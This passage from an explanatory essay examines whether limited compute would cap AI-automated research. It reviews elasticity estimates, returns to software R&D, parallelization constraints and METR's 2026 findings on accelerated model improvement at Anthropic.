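Setting ρ to −0.2 in the formula shows how much depends on that assumption. With 900 times the labour, progress initially speeds up about tenfold, close to the median that Davidson and Houlden chose. But r falls to about 41% of its starting value, so progress accelerates further only if r began above roughly 2.5. Nearly six in ten of the r values they sample are above 1, but only about one in six is above 2.5. This calculation somewhat overstates the effect, because they had already lowered r to allow for fixed compute. Even so,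 progress would most likely jump suddenly to about ten times today's pace and then gradually slow.

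## What the estimates and the recent speed-up show

Davidson and his critics had to borrow or guess the elasticity of substitution, because nobody had measured it in AI research. Whitfill and Wu first tried to estimate it in 2025, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year.

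### Opposite answers from the same labs

Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from how labs respond to prices. Computing has become far cheaper relative to researchers' wages, so if chips can easily do the work of people, labs should have bought much more computing per employee. Whitfill and Wu plot research compute per employee against the wage divided by the price of computing, both on logarithmic scales, and the slope of the line is σ.

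Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.58 when they use raw compute as the input, so chips and researchers look like strong substitutes. When they count near-frontier experiments instead, the estimate drops to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The results are opposite because a unit of computing became much cheaper relative to wages, while a near-frontier experiment became more expensive. Labs spent a growing share of their budgets on compute even as its price fell. Buyers do that when they can substitute compute for labor. Near-frontier experiments became more expensive because training runs grew faster than the price of computing fell. If labs spend a growing share of their budgets on these experiments even as the price rises, they probably can't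 replace them with labor.

If σ is above 1, automated researchers can make up for the missing chips, and a software intelligence explosion only requires r, the returns to software research, to be above 1. If σ is below 1, fixed compute caps research input. Progress could then keep accelerating only if discoveries made later ones so much easier that a human team of constant size would also set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. In deriving these conditions, they assume that better algorithms don't increase the supply of useful experiments. If efficiency gains multiply experiments as fast as they multiply researchers, as Davidson suggests, an r above 1 is enough for an explosion whatever σ is.

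The near-frontier result depends heavily on Whitfill and Wu's assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute. Under that assumption, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in their data. The data therefore can't show how labs adjusted that number as experiments became more expensive, which is what σ is meant to measure. Training compute also appears on both sides of their equation, which helps explain why the equation accounts for 98% of the variation in the data.

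The raw-compute result is also less secure than it looks. The estimate stays above 1 when Whitfill and Wu leave out 2024, use only DeepMind's data or start in 2020, but it falls to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently. They describe this as qualitatively similar, although 1 is the threshold that matters in their own theory. Once they allow for errors in the data, the margin around the near-frontier estimate includes 0.7, the manufacturing figure that Erdil and Barnett borrowed. A year later, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu wrote with seven other economists, described the pair's earlier findings as "inconclusive".

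### How quickly research gets harder

Shulman's estimate that each doubling of efficiency takes 25 to 35% more effort than the last corresponds to an r of about 3.1 to 2.3. Most published estimates are much closer to 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* defines r through an equation for the growth rate of efficiency:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × R^λ, with r = λ ÷ β

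Here A is algorithmic efficiency and R is the research effort at a given moment. A larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly, λ measures how much it helps to add effort all at once, and θ is a constant. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, r equals that rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. Shulman's estimate rests on the same comparison, with the size of the workforce as the measure of effort, so the definitions match. (The conversion from his percentages is exact only if λ is 1, so that twice as many researchers do twice as much useful work in a month.)

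The estimates differ mainly in what they count as research effort.

| Estimate | Effort counted | r |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman | Research workforce | 2.3 to 3.1 |
| Stockfish, a chess program | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 |
| Computer vision and three other software fields | Authors of papers | medians above 1 |
| OpenAI, 2022 to 2025 | Staff and compute | about 0.96 |

Epoch AI has its best data for Stockfish, whose developers measure the gain from every change. The estimate's standard error is 0.15, so the true value could be above 1. However, effort here means the number of tests, which are experiments run on computers, so the estimate is weak evidence of what more programmers could do with the same number of tests. For each of the other four fields, Epoch AI had only an average growth rate, and none of the results is statistically distinguishable from 1.

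The OpenAI figure is calculated from growth rates that Epoch AI researchers compiled in 2025. Each year, the company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while algorithmic efficiency in language models roughly tripled. If staff were the only input, r would be 1.3, but it is 0.96 when compute is also counted and given two-thirds of the weight.

That weight comes from OpenAI's 2024 budget. Salaries of $700 million and research compute of $1 billion give compute a 59% share, and a broader count of research costs, including staff equity, gives about 75%. The Epoch AI researchers chose two-thirds. If σ is 1 and the supply of chips is fixed, only labour can grow, and it has the remaining one-third weight, so they divided r by three. This put all their estimates below 1, including those for computer vision and language models that had been above it.

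Giving labour the same one-third weight removes the acceleration from Shulman's example. Each doubling of efficiency still doubles the workforce, but that raises research input only 1.26-fold (the cube root of 2), slightly less than the 1.3-fold rise that the next doubling requires. Successive doublings then take 8, 8.3, 8.5 and 8.8 months, and ten take more than seven and a half years, compared with less than 23 months in the original example. If each doubling requires 25% more research input, Shulman's lower figure, the pace stays almost constant. If it requires 35% more, the pace slows faster.

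This is only an illustration. With a fixed stock of chips, the effort needed probably rises by more than Shulman's 30%, which would slow progress further. But the calculation counts only the number of researchers, leaving out gains from smarter researchers and from experiments that need less compute. A company that automated its research overnight would also get a large initial jump, since the 900-fold rise in labour in Davidson and Houlden's model would raise research input almost tenfold even if labour had a one-third weight.

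### Work that has to happen in sequence

A lab could have plenty of researchers and chips and still be unable to go faster. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that standard growth models let research go arbitrarily fast if enough people work on it. His counterexample is a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

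AI research has the same problem. Some calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones to finish. More chips allow more runs side by side, but shortening each run takes better technology, such as faster chips. If every test lasts a week and each idea depends on the previous result, a lab gets 52 rounds a year whether it has one data centre or ten. Coordination is a limit too, since a million researchers are useful only if they avoid repeating each other's work, learn from one another's results and combine their work.

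Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for whatever allows more research to happen at once, such as Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of AI agents. Automation makes research inputs grow very quickly, and the outcome depends on whether parallelization technology keeps up with them.

| How fast parallelization technology improves | What happens after automation |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research inputs | The standard models hold, and the usual conditions decide whether there is an explosion |
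| Faster than the technology being developed, but slower than research inputs | An explosion still happens, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Growth may be faster than before, but it doesn't accelerate indefinitely |

Hardly anyone has studied which case applies to AI. Automated researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs immediately. Trammell thinks this could bring a large one-time jump. But copies of a model currently have much the same biases, so a team of them is less varied than a human team of the same size. Trammell's limit applies to the number of researchers, and smarter ones might need fewer rounds of testing.

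His argument also limits Shulman's reply about adding chips. Extra chips let researchers run more experiments at once, but they don't shorten a chain of experiments in which each depends on the last.

### The speed-up of 2026

In November 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its findings after spending eleven weeks reviewing internal data at Anthropic and interviewing about 15 of its employees. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises the main estimate, which is that since October 2025 Anthropic's models have improved on well-specified tasks at 1.9 times the rate of the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

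METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers can't fully check these judgements because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

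If METR is right about the 80%, the most extreme form of the compute objection is wrong, at least for now, because AI labour has sped up research that also needs chips. But a doubling of the pace is well below even the ceiling of about sixfold implied by the manufacturing elasticity. A moderate increase in labour would be expected to produce that doubling whether σ is 0.7 or 1.

The stock of chips was also growing throughout. METR's finding is about whether faster growth in training compute caused the change of pace. Compute that grows at its usual rate can't cause such a change, but it still contributes to progress. Suppose compute kept contributing 0.5, the half share that Davidson and Houlden give it, while the total pace of progress rose from 1 to 1.9. Software's contribution would have risen from 0.5 to 1.4. If the stock of chips stopped growing, the 0.5 would disappear, and the 1.4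 would be harder to sustain because labs could no longer keep adding experiments. If labour and research compute both normally triple each year and compute has two-thirds of the weight, labour alone would have to grow 27-fold a year to keep research input tripling.

Anthropic's safety policy makes a similar distinction. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research, if the cause is plausibly AI and not faster growth in compute or other inputs. A lab can cross this threshold while adding chips as fast as it always has. Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed it. Days later, in an amended securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what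 it expected from future models, not because of what it had observed from current models.

Cotra also notes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. A speed-up alone does not show that the acceleration will compound. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model with a reproduction number, like an epidemic's, that is above 1 when the effects of each improvement grow from one development cycle to the next. In the model, progress can be rapid while the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration.

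*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers a rough test of whether the feedback can sustain itself, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. Each additional point on the index takes roughly 15% more effective compute, so with an r of about 1, each point must raise research productivity by at least 15% for the feedback to sustain itself. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude had made them about four times as productive. The company's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, so the reported increase works out to about 9% a point.

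The nine economists think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but they also think the gain per point has been rising, so the average may understate the recent effect. The survey covers only the engineers' own work, not the whole research process. If labour has only a third of the weight, the gain falls to about 3% a point. Two of the nine, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, list reasons an acceleration might fizzle out in a note on the work for METR (2026), including shortages of experiments, data and training compute. They do not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and say they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

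Today's AI also falls well short of the automated researcher in Shulman's argument. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as one in a human-written paper they had never seen. The paper's technique trains a model to learn from its own mistakes. The best attempts achieved 15% of its performance gain, even though the models ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. This is an early result for a single technique, but it suggests that the speed-up at Anthropic comes from AI that helps human researchers. If so, the speed-up provides little evidence about what happens once AI replaces them and labour grows a thousandfold.

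### Experiments that could measure the limit

A lab could test this most directly by giving its research teams random amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure σ. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* warns that such trials are expensive and suggests using AI agents as the labour. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

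A survey like this could show which input matters more today, but it could hardly reveal a ceiling on the pace of research. In the formula with equal weights, doubling the researchers raises the pace by 41% if σ is 1 and by 38% if σ is 0.7, and no manager could judge so small a difference. The two values give clearly different results only when labour grows a hundredfold or more, and only teams of AI agents can grow that much in an experiment.

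Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient to train. Researchers would measure each group's progress over a fixed period, find the group size at which extra agents mostly duplicate work, and test how that size changes with better coordination tools. Bigger groups would get further in the same time and so reach harder problems, and the experiment would need to be designed so that the resulting slowdown isn't mistaken for poor coordination. Repeating the experiment with different compute budgets would also show how well extra agents make up for having less compute.

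A small model can't show whether the same holds for near-frontier experiments. Epoch AI researchers have proposed testing whether algorithms developed in small training runs still work in large ones, and randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers. But they point out that a full-scale test needs enough computing power for a frontier training run, which only a few organisations have.
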